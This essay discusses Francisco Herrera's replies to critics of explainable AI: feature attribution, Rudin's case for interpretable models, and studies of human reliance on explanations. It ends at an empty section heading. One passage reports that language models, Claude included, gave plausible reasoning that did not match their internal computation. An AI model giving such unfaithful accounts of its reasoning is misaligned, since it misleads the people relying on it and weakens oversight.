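# Francisco Herrera on the criticisms of explainable AI and on human–AI collaboration

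## What is explainable AI, and what do its critics object to?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the study of how to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Interest in it grew rapidly from around 2017, as deep neural networks replaced simpler programs in one task after another. These networks contain millions of numbers, arranged in layers and tuned to fit their training data, and even their builders cannot tell from those numbers why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers call such models black boxes.

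Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada, co-wrote a widely used survey of explainable AI. Since 2024 he has published a series of papers responding to the field's critics, some of whom think that many of its methods serve no clear purpose. He accepts much of their criticism but maintains that people whose health, credit or legal position depends on an AI system need explanations of what it does.

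### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. If the model is a short list of rules, such as refusing anyone with a credit score under 600 unless they have held the same job for ten years, the applicant can trace the refusal by hand without a separate explanation. Such a model is called interpretable. If the bank uses a neural network, nobody can trace the refusal this way, so the bank has to apply a separate method to the trained model to produce a post-hoc explanation.

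Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, works through a case of this kind. The applicant has a credit score of 580, an income of $25,000, debts of $10,000 and more than six years in employment. SHAP, one of the two best-known post-hoc methods, gives each input a score for how far it pushed the model's output up or down: −0.35 for the credit score, −0.25 for income, −0.15 for debt and +0.10 for length of employment. The method is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings according to how much each player adds, on average, to the possible combinations of the others. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. If the model uses only these four inputs, its output for this applicant is therefore 0.65 below average.

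LIME, the other well-known method, produces a similar list in a different way. It generates many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation, and they hold only for applications close to the original. Both methods are forms of feature attribution.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the decision to be different. In Herrera's example, an income of about $43,000 would probably have led the model to approve the application. The applicant gets a target but learns very little about how the model works.

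### Herrera's papers from 2020 to 2026

In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) sorted about 400 contributions into a taxonomy and proposed a definition of the field built around the audience for an explanation. The journal *Information Fusion* published the survey in 2020. Herrera also co-wrote a second survey with the same main title (Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2023). He and eighteen other researchers then wrote a manifesto, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), which *Information Fusion* published in 2024. It lists 27 open problems in nine categories, and several of the categories, such as clarifying concepts and evaluating methods, match the critics' complaints.

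Herrera's own reply to the critics began with *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an eight-page invited paper for a conference in Belgrade. He expanded it into the central work of the series, *Reflections and attentiveness on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which appeared in *Information Fusion* in September 2025. In the abstract he promises "six key axes" but numbers only the first. Taken in order, they seem to be these:

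1. the need for explanation when black boxes dominate
2. the definition of XAI in terms of audience and understanding
3. the criticisms, and how mature the field is
4. explanations as a bridge between models and the people who decide with them
5. medicine as a case study
6. a framework for rating maturity by practicality, auditability and governance, which he calls the PAG-XAI index

Under the second heading, Herrera discusses Biecek and Samek's 2024 distinction between RED and BLUE explanations. RED explanations (research, explore, debug) are for developers and auditors, and BLUE explanations (responsible, legality, trust, ethics) are for users, patients and the public.

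Two more papers are dated May 2025. One is the paper on language models with the loan example. The other, *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, written with Calderon, argues that institutions should govern opacity where they cannot remove it. The latest paper, *Co-Explainers*, by Herrera, García and colleagues, was published on 10 March 2026 and proposes systems that revise their explanations in dialogue with users. In both the language-model paper and *Co-Explainers*, Herrera sums up the central paper with the phrase "actionable understanding", meaning that an explanation should let a doctor or a teacher reason with an output, contest it or check it.

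### Methods without a purpose

The 2024 paper has the detailed replies. Some of the critics Herrera discusses there attack the reliability of particular methods, especially SHAP. Others make the more basic complaint that researchers in the field do not know what their explanations are for or how to tell good ones from bad.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list eight misconceptions. They consider the most important to be the belief that an explanation method needs no purpose. In the typical paper, as they describe it, researchers note that models are black boxes, cite trust or debugging as the reason to want explanations, present some formalism and a few attractive images, and then show that their method beats others on a benchmark they invented themselves. Readers never learn who would use the method or for what. If researchers cannot think of a single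 situation in which an explanation would help its recipient, Freiesleben and König advise them to throw the technique away.

The right counterfactual explanation depends on its purpose, even when the person, model and decision are the same. A rejected loan applicant who wants to be approved next year needs to know what she can change, so the explanation should leave out her age. If she suspects discrimination and wants to contest the refusal, her age may be the most useful thing to include. Freiesleben and König conclude that no single technique, including SHAP, can be best for every purpose.

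Herrera concedes this outright. He calls their paper a "fairly in-depth analysis" of the field's problems and agrees that every study should state why it offers an explanation and what for. The 2025 abstract includes the same demand as one of three "key reflections." By 2026, Herrera and colleagues had gone further, taking up an argument by Alpsancar and co-authors (2025) that explanations have value only relative to specific ends, which their designers must spell out. Appeals to "user needs" do not meet that standard, because the designer or the institution has often decided what users need.

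The wider field has been slower to change. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas recalls organising a workshop for applied work and being surprised by how few applied papers came in. One workshop's submissions are weak evidence about a whole field, though the organisers had specifically asked for applied papers. The experience contributed to a position paper that Moshkovitz, Srinivas and Semenova (2026) presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

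### Benchmarks without right answers

Explanations of a model's output can't be checked against known correct answers, as an image classifier's labels can. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that writing those answers would require already knowing how the model reached that output. Freiesleben and König accuse parts of the field of testing explanations anyway, with benchmarks that become "advertisement space". They say researchers pick a formal property, tune their own method to score well on it, and then use it to grade other people's methods, including those designed for quite different uses.

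They propose choosing each method's test according to its purpose. For a debugging method, the test would be whether developers fix more bugs with it. For a method meant to tell refused applicants what to do next, the test would cover the steps it recommends. They don't ask for human studies when two methods estimate the same quantity in a model, because speed and accuracy are enough to compare them.

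Weber, Johs, Goel and Marques-Silva (2024), in *XAI Is in Trouble*, add that researchers have proposed many ways of evaluating explanations and that none has won broad adoption. (They also dispute the assumption that explanations create trust, and Herrera admits that the evidence for it may be insufficient.)

Herrera offers two approaches to evaluation, but neither quite meets the objection. The first is REVEL, a framework he developed with Sevillano-García and Luengo in 2023 to score LIME-style explanations on several quantitative measures. As he describes them, these measures assess qualities of the explanation itself, and he names no task in which someone would benefit from a high-scoring explanation. This is close to the practice Freiesleben and König criticize. In the 2024 version of the second, the maturity framework, Herrera asks whether explanations work in practice, whether rules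 and standards govern them, and whether outsiders can audit the system. These are reasonable questions to ask of a bank or a hospital, but he gives no measure of whether an explanation matches what the model computed. He ends the paper by acknowledging that metrics need a much closer look, so he probably concedes this criticism.

This criticism still stands. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (August 2026) again reports that the field lacks scientific consensus and standard procedures, and cites a review of 381 XAI papers in which only 5% focused explicitly on deeper evaluation.

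### Explanations that feel right

Freiesleben and König criticize the many papers that treat a heatmap as evidence that a model can be trusted because its bright patches fall on the parts of a photographed object that a person would look at. They argue that a method tuned until its output looks sensible to people may no longer describe the model accurately. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. A program that is given only a loan refusal and asked to explain it can produce only justifications. People often do the same with their own choices, but Freiesleben and König reply that this is no reason to accept it from a machine.

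Herrera reports the objection accurately in 2024 but seems to forget it two sections later. He recommends concept-based explanations, which describe an image classifier's decision in terms of recognisable features instead of pixels, because they resemble human reasoning and are more intuitive. He also recommends prototypes, meaning typical examples of a category, because people often categorise by example. These are good reasons to expect that people will like the explanations, but they are not evidence that the network works that way. Freiesleben and König doubt that it does. They note that switching off a unit that appears to stand for wings in a bird classifier often makes little or no difference to the output.

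In the same paper, Herrera quotes a partial defence from the philosopher John Zerilli, who argued in 2022 that the field was broadly right to put interpretability ahead of completeness, and that a good-enough explanation should do unless someone urgently needs a deeper one. This defends explanations that leave things out, as every simple explanation of a complicated model must, but not explanations that describe something the model never did.

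Herrera gave a better answer a year later in the language-model paper. He distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, how understandable and convincing its audience finds it. He warns that language models can produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful.

### A definition built on the audience

Weber and co-authors also argue that researchers disagree about the scope of XAI and that its definitions lack cohesion and precision. Herrera does not concede this point, because he thinks the 2020 survey already contains a definition that the field can agree on.

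Barredo Arrieta and colleagues based their definition of explainable AI on the *Cambridge Dictionary*, where an explanation is the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. They noted that when a model gives the explanation, which details are needed and whether they are clear both depend on the audience. A developer and a patient want different details, and what is clear to one may be opaque to the other. They therefore defined an AI as explainable, relative to a given audience, if it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". Herrera defended this definition in 2024 with a medical example in which the programmer, the company that owns the system, the doctor and the patient each mean something different by understanding it.

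That makes the definition more precise, since it rules out calling a system explainable without saying to whom. But the audience does not determine what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants a loan next year and one who wants to contest the refusal belong to the same audience but need different counterfactuals. The survey treats such purposes as implicit in the definition, so its wording omits Freiesleben and König's main demand.

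A more serious problem is that a false explanation might satisfy the definition. The words "its functioning" arguably rule this out, since a made-up story does not make the model's functioning clear. But Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that whether an explanation has succeeded depends completely on the audience, and the audience for a black box usually cannot check the explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, conclude that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness, so false explanations will pass if the test is user satisfaction.

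Herrera's own loan example shows how easily this happens. In his dialogue, the system tells the applicant that a credit score of 580 is below the minimum usually associated with approval. That may be true of the bank's lending, but a SHAP score of −0.35 doesn't indicate a minimum, and nothing in the example shows that the model applied one. An applicant would find the reply clear, but it also leaves out her debt, which counted against her more than her employment counted in her favor. Herrera uses the exchange to illustrate the strengths of explanation by language model, though he adds that making such replies more faithful is an open challenge.

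In their list of terms, a few paragraphs before they define explainable AI, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe an explanation as an interface that is both comprehensible to humans and "an accurate proxy of the decision maker". Their definition leaves out the accuracy requirement. Herrera repeated the 2020 definition unchanged in 2024 and again in May 2025, where he introduces faithfulness a page later as a separate dimension. So he plainly does not think a clear but false explanation is good enough, yet the definition he offers as the field's common ground allows one.

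The field has not agreed on this either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, from February 2026, still identifies confusion about levels of explanation and about causation, and calls for a change of paradigm. If "an accurate proxy" were put back into the definition, anyone who called a system explainable would have to show that the explanation is true of the model, as well as clear to its audience.

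## Can explanations of a black box be relied on, or should interpretable models replace it?

Herrera builds his loan example on SHAP, a method that has drawn harsh criticism. In his 2024 paper, he reports Huang and Marques-Silva's argument that Shapley values can mislead people about which inputs matter most. (Marques-Silva also co-wrote *XAI Is in Trouble*.) The pair called the continued use of SHAP tools "a reason of concern" where the risks are high or safety is at stake. Herrera quotes the warning but doesn't answer it, and later in the paper he writes that SHAP and LIME make a model's decisions easier to validate.

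### How a Shapley value can mislead

A very small model can show the problem. It has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is 4 when B is 0, and 0 when B is 1. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and A alone determines it, because changing B would make no difference.

To calculate the Shapley values, one first works out what output to expect from knowing only some of the inputs, averaging over the rest. If all four combinations are equally likely, the results are:

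| What one knows | Expected output |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1 + 1 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 1.5 |
| A = 1 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| B = 1 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 |

An input's Shapley value is the change in the expected output from learning that input, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be learned. Learning A first moves the expectation from 1.5 to 1, a change of −0.5. Learning A after B moves it from 0.5 to 1, a change of +0.5. These changes cancel, so A scores 0. Learning B first changes the expectation by −1, and learning it after A changes nothing, so B scores −0.5. A loan officer who treated these scores as measures of importance would focus on B, the wrong input.

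A defender of SHAP can reply that the arithmetic is correct and the loan officer has misread it. The scores add up to −0.5, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 1.5, and that is all SHAP scores are meant to do. The Shapley formula only divides up a quantity called the value function, which someone has to choose, and a different choice gives different scores. For instance, the value could be 1 if the known inputs guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. Knowing A guarantees the output and knowing B does not, so A would then score 1 and B would score 0.

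That corrects the example, but it takes a lot of computation. Proving that some inputs guarantee an output means showing that no combination of the other inputs changes it, and 30 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations. Freiesleben and König want each method to come with clear instructions on how to interpret it. This would help a researcher, but an applicant who sees −0.35 beside her credit score has no way of knowing what that number measures.

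### Probing a model where it has no data

Freiesleben and König have another objection, which applies to LIME and counterfactuals as well as SHAP. All of these methods feed a model altered inputs, some of which describe applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years in employment. The model's training data included no such people, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), which draws on their critique, notes that models can disagree on such inputs even when they learned from the same data and do equally well on a test set.

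In the small model, suppose no real case has both A and B at 0. The output of 4 for that combination is then an accident of training, and a second model that matches the first on every real case might give 0 there instead. The second model's Shapley values would be 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Two banks using these models could therefore make the same decision about every actual applicant but explain it differently.

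Freiesleben and König recommend keeping explanations within the range of the data for most purposes. Averaging only over the three combinations that occur gives A a score of about 0.42 and B about −0.08. This is a clear improvement, but B still gets a nonzero score in a case where it makes no difference. With hundreds of inputs, it is also hard to know which combinations are realistic.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

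Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should stop using black boxes in medicine, criminal justice and other fields where mistakes do serious harm. The argument's premises are that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains, and that an interpretable model need not be less accurate.

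She argues that every post-hoc explanation must be unfaithful to the black box somewhere, because one that matched it in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and people who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust either the explanation or the model.

This is too strong. It applies to an explanation meant to copy the whole model, but a counterfactual is a much smaller claim, such as that the model would have approved the applicant with an income of $43,000. The bank can check this by running the model again. Rudin's main complaint about counterfactuals is that they may not be useful. One applicant might find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt and save more, another to find a job that pays $500 a week more, and the bank doesn't know which is easier for a given applicant.

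Rudin's example from criminal justice is harder to answer. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in all the data sets Rudin has worked with, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule that black people will be arrested. That rule would give a reason the original model never used. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history.

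COMPAS also supplies some of her evidence on accuracy. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. CORELS finds such lists by minimising

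share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

The length of the COMPAS questionnaire makes typing errors likely. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error. (With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%.) COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. If they had three printed rules instead, they could see which factors were left out.

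The comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it looks, though, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin says its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if it weren't a trade secret. The Florida result therefore shows that secrecy and 130 factors did not make COMPAS more accurate than three rules, but not that three rules can match deep learning.

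Her credit example comes closer. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model, in which each input adds a separate amount to the result. She reports that interpretable models did as well as explained black boxes on these data, and the additive model won the FICO Recognition Prize.

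Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results elsewhere. With finite data, many different models are often almost equally accurate, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a hypothesis, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, cites later work showing that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain an interpretable model.

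Her proposals for governments are more moderate than her title. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She admits that interpretable models can take much more work to build, and that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful projects.

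Others have since taken her side, including Swamy, Frej and Käser in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023). Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), lists a follow-up that she, Frej, Käser and others presented that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The follow-up proposes a "mixture of experts", a network that passes each input to specialised parts, with interpretability built in. They want to make neural networks themselves interpretable, which matters for data that short rule lists can't handle.

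### Tables, images and text

Herrera does not cite Rudin in the 2024 paper or in either of the papers from May 2025, although all three bear on the question she raised. The 2020 survey does cite her, and it mostly agrees. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that complex models are not necessarily more accurate when the data are well structured and the inputs are good. They think the trade-off is real when the underlying pattern is complicated and there are enough varied data to learn it. They also pass on guidelines that recommend considering interpretable models first. (They then illustrate the trade-off with a "tentative" diagram inspired by earlier work from DARPA, the American military research agency. Rudin criticizes a DARPA diagram of this kind for having no data behind it.)

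In 2024 Herrera makes much the same distinction, writing that people can design meaningful inputs for tabular data but not for images, video or text. An applicant's debt is meaningful on its own, but the brightness of one pixel in a chest X-ray tells a reader almost nothing. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) makes this point directly against Rudin. It accepts that simple models are clearly preferable for small, structured data sets, but argues that some of the most important medical uses of AI, such as medical imaging, have depended on black boxes.

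For images, Rudin proposes a network with prototypes built into it. During training, the network selects parts of the training pictures as prototypes, such as a typical blue jay's head. It then measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble the prototypes and chooses the species from a weighted sum of the similarities. The prototypes and their weights are part of the calculation, so nobody has to guess afterwards what the network did. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

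Herrera calls prototypes underused, but he values them mainly as an aid to understanding. An example chosen afterwards has the same problem as any other post-hoc explanation. Even prototypes built into the network show only part of how it reaches a decision. A birdwatcher can see which two image patches the network matched, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, and the layers underneath are still a deep network.

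Rudin herself grants that post-hoc explanations can catch some mistakes in images. She describes a hospital's neural network that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on some X-rays to show the machine type, and says that even an "explainable" model would have exposed the problem. An explanation doesn't have to be completely faithful to alert a developer to this kind of mistake.

### Faithful, truthful, plausible, contrastive

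Language models are Herrera's best case against replacing black boxes in general, because no list of rules or additive model can do what they do. For explanations of these models, Herrera adds two qualities to faithfulness and plausibility. A truthful explanation agrees with the facts or the source text, and a contrastive one shows why the model gave this output rather than another.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being truthful. Suppose a language model rejects an applicant because of a missed payment that never happened. An explanation that cites the missed payment is faithful, since the model did rely on it, but it isn't truthful. The applicant still needs this explanation, because it shows her which mistake to contest.

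Herrera admits that faithfulness is "notoriously hard to verify in deep networks." He describes two substitutes, robustness (an explanation stays the same when someone slightly rephrases the input) and consistency (similar inputs get similar explanations). Neither is enough to establish faithfulness, because a method could give the same false explanation every time. Fluency is weak evidence too. In an experiment by Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) that Herrera discusses, language models explained a concept, wrote multiple-choice questions from the explanation, and then, without access to the explanation, often answered their own questions incorrectly.

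His more promising suggestion is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of the dense calculations inside a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with features that people can interpret, and traced how these features led from the prompt to the answer. In related work, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's computation included Texas as a step between Dallas and the state capital, Austin. They also found cases where Claude gave plausible reasoning that did not match its internal computation.

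Rudin's argument about faithfulness applies here too, since the substitute features only approximate the original network. But researchers can test the result. If they suppress a feature and the output changes as predicted, they have causal evidence that SHAP scores alone don't provide. Herrera also reports the limits that Rai and colleagues (2025) identify: the work takes a lot of human effort, researchers tend to study whatever is easiest to analyse, and the field has no standard measure of whether a finding is faithful. For now, mechanistic interpretability offers a way to check some claims about a language model, but it can't replace an interpretable model where one exists.

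### When is a good-enough explanation enough?

Zerilli defends good-enough, or "satisficing", explanations. In the passage Herrera quotes, Zerilli is prepared to give up completeness and "even realism" for explanations that people can understand, so this defence may not answer Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods.

But the cases Rudin writes about fall under Zerilli's exception for urgent needs. Someone refused bail has a much stronger claim to the real reasons than someone wondering why a website recommended a film. Zerilli and Rudin could therefore both be right. Herrera can use Zerilli to defend rough explanations in everyday software, but most of Herrera's own examples come from hospitals, courts and banks. Herrera's later emphasis on faithfulness is also hard to reconcile with giving up realism.

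### Opacity that somebody chose

In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón defend the use of black boxes by distinguishing two kinds of opacity. Accidental opacity comes from things an institution could fix, such as poor documentation, a confusing interface or secrecy. Their example is a welfare agency that rejects applicants without explanation and then adds specific reasons and a way to appeal. "Per se" opacity comes from the model's own complexity, which even experts with full access cannot follow. They connect this to Boge's 2022 distinction between opacity about how a network was trained and opacity about what its internal states represent.

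COMPAS is accidentally opaque by this definition, since its owner could publish it. A neural network that reads X-rays is a better example of per se opacity. But whether opacity is avoidable also depends on which other models the institution could have used. If an additive model would predict loan defaults just as well, a bank that uses a neural network could remove the opacity by switching models. Herrera and Calderón's advice for reducing accidental opacity covers interfaces, documentation and data quality, but not trying a simpler model.

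They recommend using SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as checkpoints for the remaining opacity, and strictly limiting how people use the model. In one example, they expect too much of SHAP. A national healthcare agency's model for specialist referrals gives low priority to a 62-year-old with chronic kidney disease, and a SHAP analysis supposedly traces the mistake to the training data, in which younger patients with similar test results often recovered without treatment. SHAP might show that kidney function had little influence on the recommendation, but someone would have to examine the data to find out why. The effective safeguard in this example is the doctor, who recognises that the recommendation makes no medical sense and overrides it.

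Herrera and Calderón's loan example is a good argument for Rudin's position. Several banks use a deep learning model trained on credit data, income records and behavioural indicators. Similar applicants get very different explanations, and even the technically accurate ones are incomprehensible or give customers little to act on. Applicants from marginalised groups do worse, and nobody can trace the disparity to a single variable. Herrera and Calderón respond with public reporting, audits, an ethics board and an ombudsperson. They mention "algorithmic simplification" in a separate example about university admissions, but only as a remedy after overseers have found the opacity unacceptable.

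Rudin would want the banks to try the simpler model before they deploy the complex one. Herrera has little reason to object, since the survey he co-wrote recommends the same order and he and Rudin largely agree about structured data such as credit records. If the simpler model proved as accurate, a rejected applicant could read the reasons directly from it, though the banks would still have to check it for discrimination.

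## Do explanations help people who decide with AI?

Papers on explainable AI often begin by assuming that people will trust a model more if its outputs are explained. Herrera summarised this assumption in 2024 as three claims: people don't trust black boxes, this is because nobody can see how they work, and explanations promote trust. Weber and colleagues find too little evidence for any of these claims, but increasing trust remains a common motive for explaining AI. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing field that promotes explanations for their potential to increase trust and adoption.

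Herrera's concession that the evidence may be insufficient applies only to the general claim. He still defends that claim for high-risk settings such as healthcare and finance, where he thinks people must understand the reasons for an AI's decision before they can trust and accept it. He cites no experiment for this. Instead, he adopts the title of a paper by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, as "an aphorism and fundamental goal". This is an odd choice, because Chen and colleagues found that one very common kind of explanation left people relying on the AI when it was wrong. Herrera admits in his concluding remarks that he has not addressed this risk.

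### Trust and appropriate reliance

Suppose a model classifies 100 scans, each with two possible answers, and gets 80 right. A doctor who always accepts its answer will also get 80 right. Another doctor accepts 75 of the model's 80 correct answers and overrules 15 of its 20 wrong ones, so she gets 90 right. If an explanation persuaded her to accept every answer, she would trust the model more but misdiagnose ten more patients.

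Researchers call the second doctor's behaviour appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Accepting its wrong answers is overreliance. Atf and Lewis point out that trust and explanation can conflict, since explanations prompt people to examine a model's output critically, while full trust means not constantly doubting it.

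### Intuition, centaurs and co-intelligence

In the 2025 paper, Herrera connects explanation with three ideas about how people and AI can work together. One is the role of intuition, which Chen and colleagues define broadly as the beliefs people bring to a decision from knowledge, experience or pattern recognition. A radiologist, for example, knows where to look on an X-ray and may form a quick opinion before seeing the model's output.

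The term "centaur" comes from chess, where it describes a human player who works with a computer. The hope is that human judgement and machine calculation together will do better than either alone. "Co-intelligence" is the title of a 2024 book by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor, who advises people to treat AI as a colleague, use it in most of their work and check what it produces.

These ideas all depend on a person who has something to add and knows when to add it. That is probably why the first of Herrera's "key reflections" is that XAI must increase "cognitive engagement with explanations", meaning it must make people think about them. Chen and colleagues review earlier research that also suggests this. In one experiment, Buçinca and co-authors forced participants to slow down and engage with the explanations. The participants relied on the AI more appropriately but liked the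 experience less. Vasconcelos and co-authors found that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI, so they often won't check an explanation if doing so takes a lot of work.

Herrera takes medicine as his case study because researchers have studied collaboration between doctors and AI so extensively. Medicine also suits his argument, since doctors can test an explanation against their own expertise. But another of his key reflections is that XAI is crucial to building society's trust in AI. This may not fit well with his argument, because a doctor who thinks hard about an explanation may conclude that the model deserves less trust.

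### When people accept wrong advice

Chen and colleagues recruited 26 people, most with graduate degrees and experience of machine learning. Half used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant decided 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with a model's prediction and an explanation. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong on 6 of the 16.

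For half of the cases, the explanation was a set of LIME weights. For the other half, participants saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. Accuracy came out as follows:

| | Alone | With LIME weights | With similar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The model's accuracy on these cases was 62.5%, so people who saw similar cases did better than they or the model did alone. LIME weights helped people when the model was right. When it was wrong, people who saw the weights were less accurate than when they worked alone, by 23 points for incomes and 24 for professions, although only the drop for professions was statistically significant. Participants who had answered correctly alone gave up the right answer more than half the time after seeing a wrong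 prediction with LIME weights. In four of the ten biography cases where this happened, they disagreed with the explanation but still followed the model. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less".

However, no participant saw a prediction without an explanation, so the wrong predictions may account for much of the drop. The sample is also small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. But they also review several earlier experiments that did include predictions alone, and in these, participants overrelied on the AI more when they were given feature-based explanations.

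This counts against the SHAP scores in Herrera's loan example, which are the same type of explanation. The similar cases give some support to his recommendation of prototypes, although they were near neighbours shown with their true answers, not typical examples. When the model had misjudged both neighbours, participants took that as a sign that it might be wrong again. The LIME weights didn't show them the model's mistakes in this way.

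### Explanations that are easy to check

The strongest experimental support for Herrera comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. In a second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the image led to the score.

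| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory workers: correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

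Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items people catch and the share of sound items they pass. It compensates for the small proportion of images (14%) that showed a defect or lesion.

The factory result strongly supports Herrera's position. Workers with heatmaps followed good advice more often and bad advice less often than workers who saw only a score, and they took no longer. Almost three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the model alone, which scored 95.6%. The result gives less support to the idea that people distrust black boxes, since workers who saw only a score still followed nearly all of the model's correct predictions.

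The radiologists also did better overall with heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues had expected explanations to help experts overrule wrong predictions, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of them than those without. The model's accuracy figures imply that it misclassified only 5 of the 50 X-rays, so this difference may be noise. On average, a radiologist with heatmaps made about four more correct calls on the other 45 images and only about a third of a call fewer on those five. Both groups found 90.4% of the images with lesions, so the benefit was fewer false alarms.

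Herrera's claim about medicine therefore holds in a limited sense. Heatmaps led radiologists to accept more of the model's advice, both good and bad.

The factory workers may have done better because they could check the answer. They had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting, and the heatmap showed them where to compare the two. A radiologist who looks where the heatmap points may still be unsure whether a faint shadow is a lesion. Senoner and colleagues also gave the factory task to people recruited online who lacked the workers' experience. Heatmaps improved this group's balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the workers' by 7.7. The gap should have been wider if expert knowledge were what made the heatmaps useful.

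In their 2026 paper, Herrera and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence for a shift towards interactive explanation. But each participant saw one fixed heatmap per image and could not question it, so the results support static explanations.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested the concept-based explanations that Herrera recommended in 2024. They used networks that first predict named features and then compute an answer from them. In their larger study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The features included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card, which players could check at a glance.

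Players who saw the features chose the best move 91.0% of the time with an accurate model, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only its advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect only improvement. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Some groups could also correct the features with sliders, but this did not significantly improve accuracy and sometimes led players to trust the model too much.

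Furby and colleagues ran a smaller study with 12 dermatology clinicians, who each diagnosed ten skin images. All of them saw concept explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped.

### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

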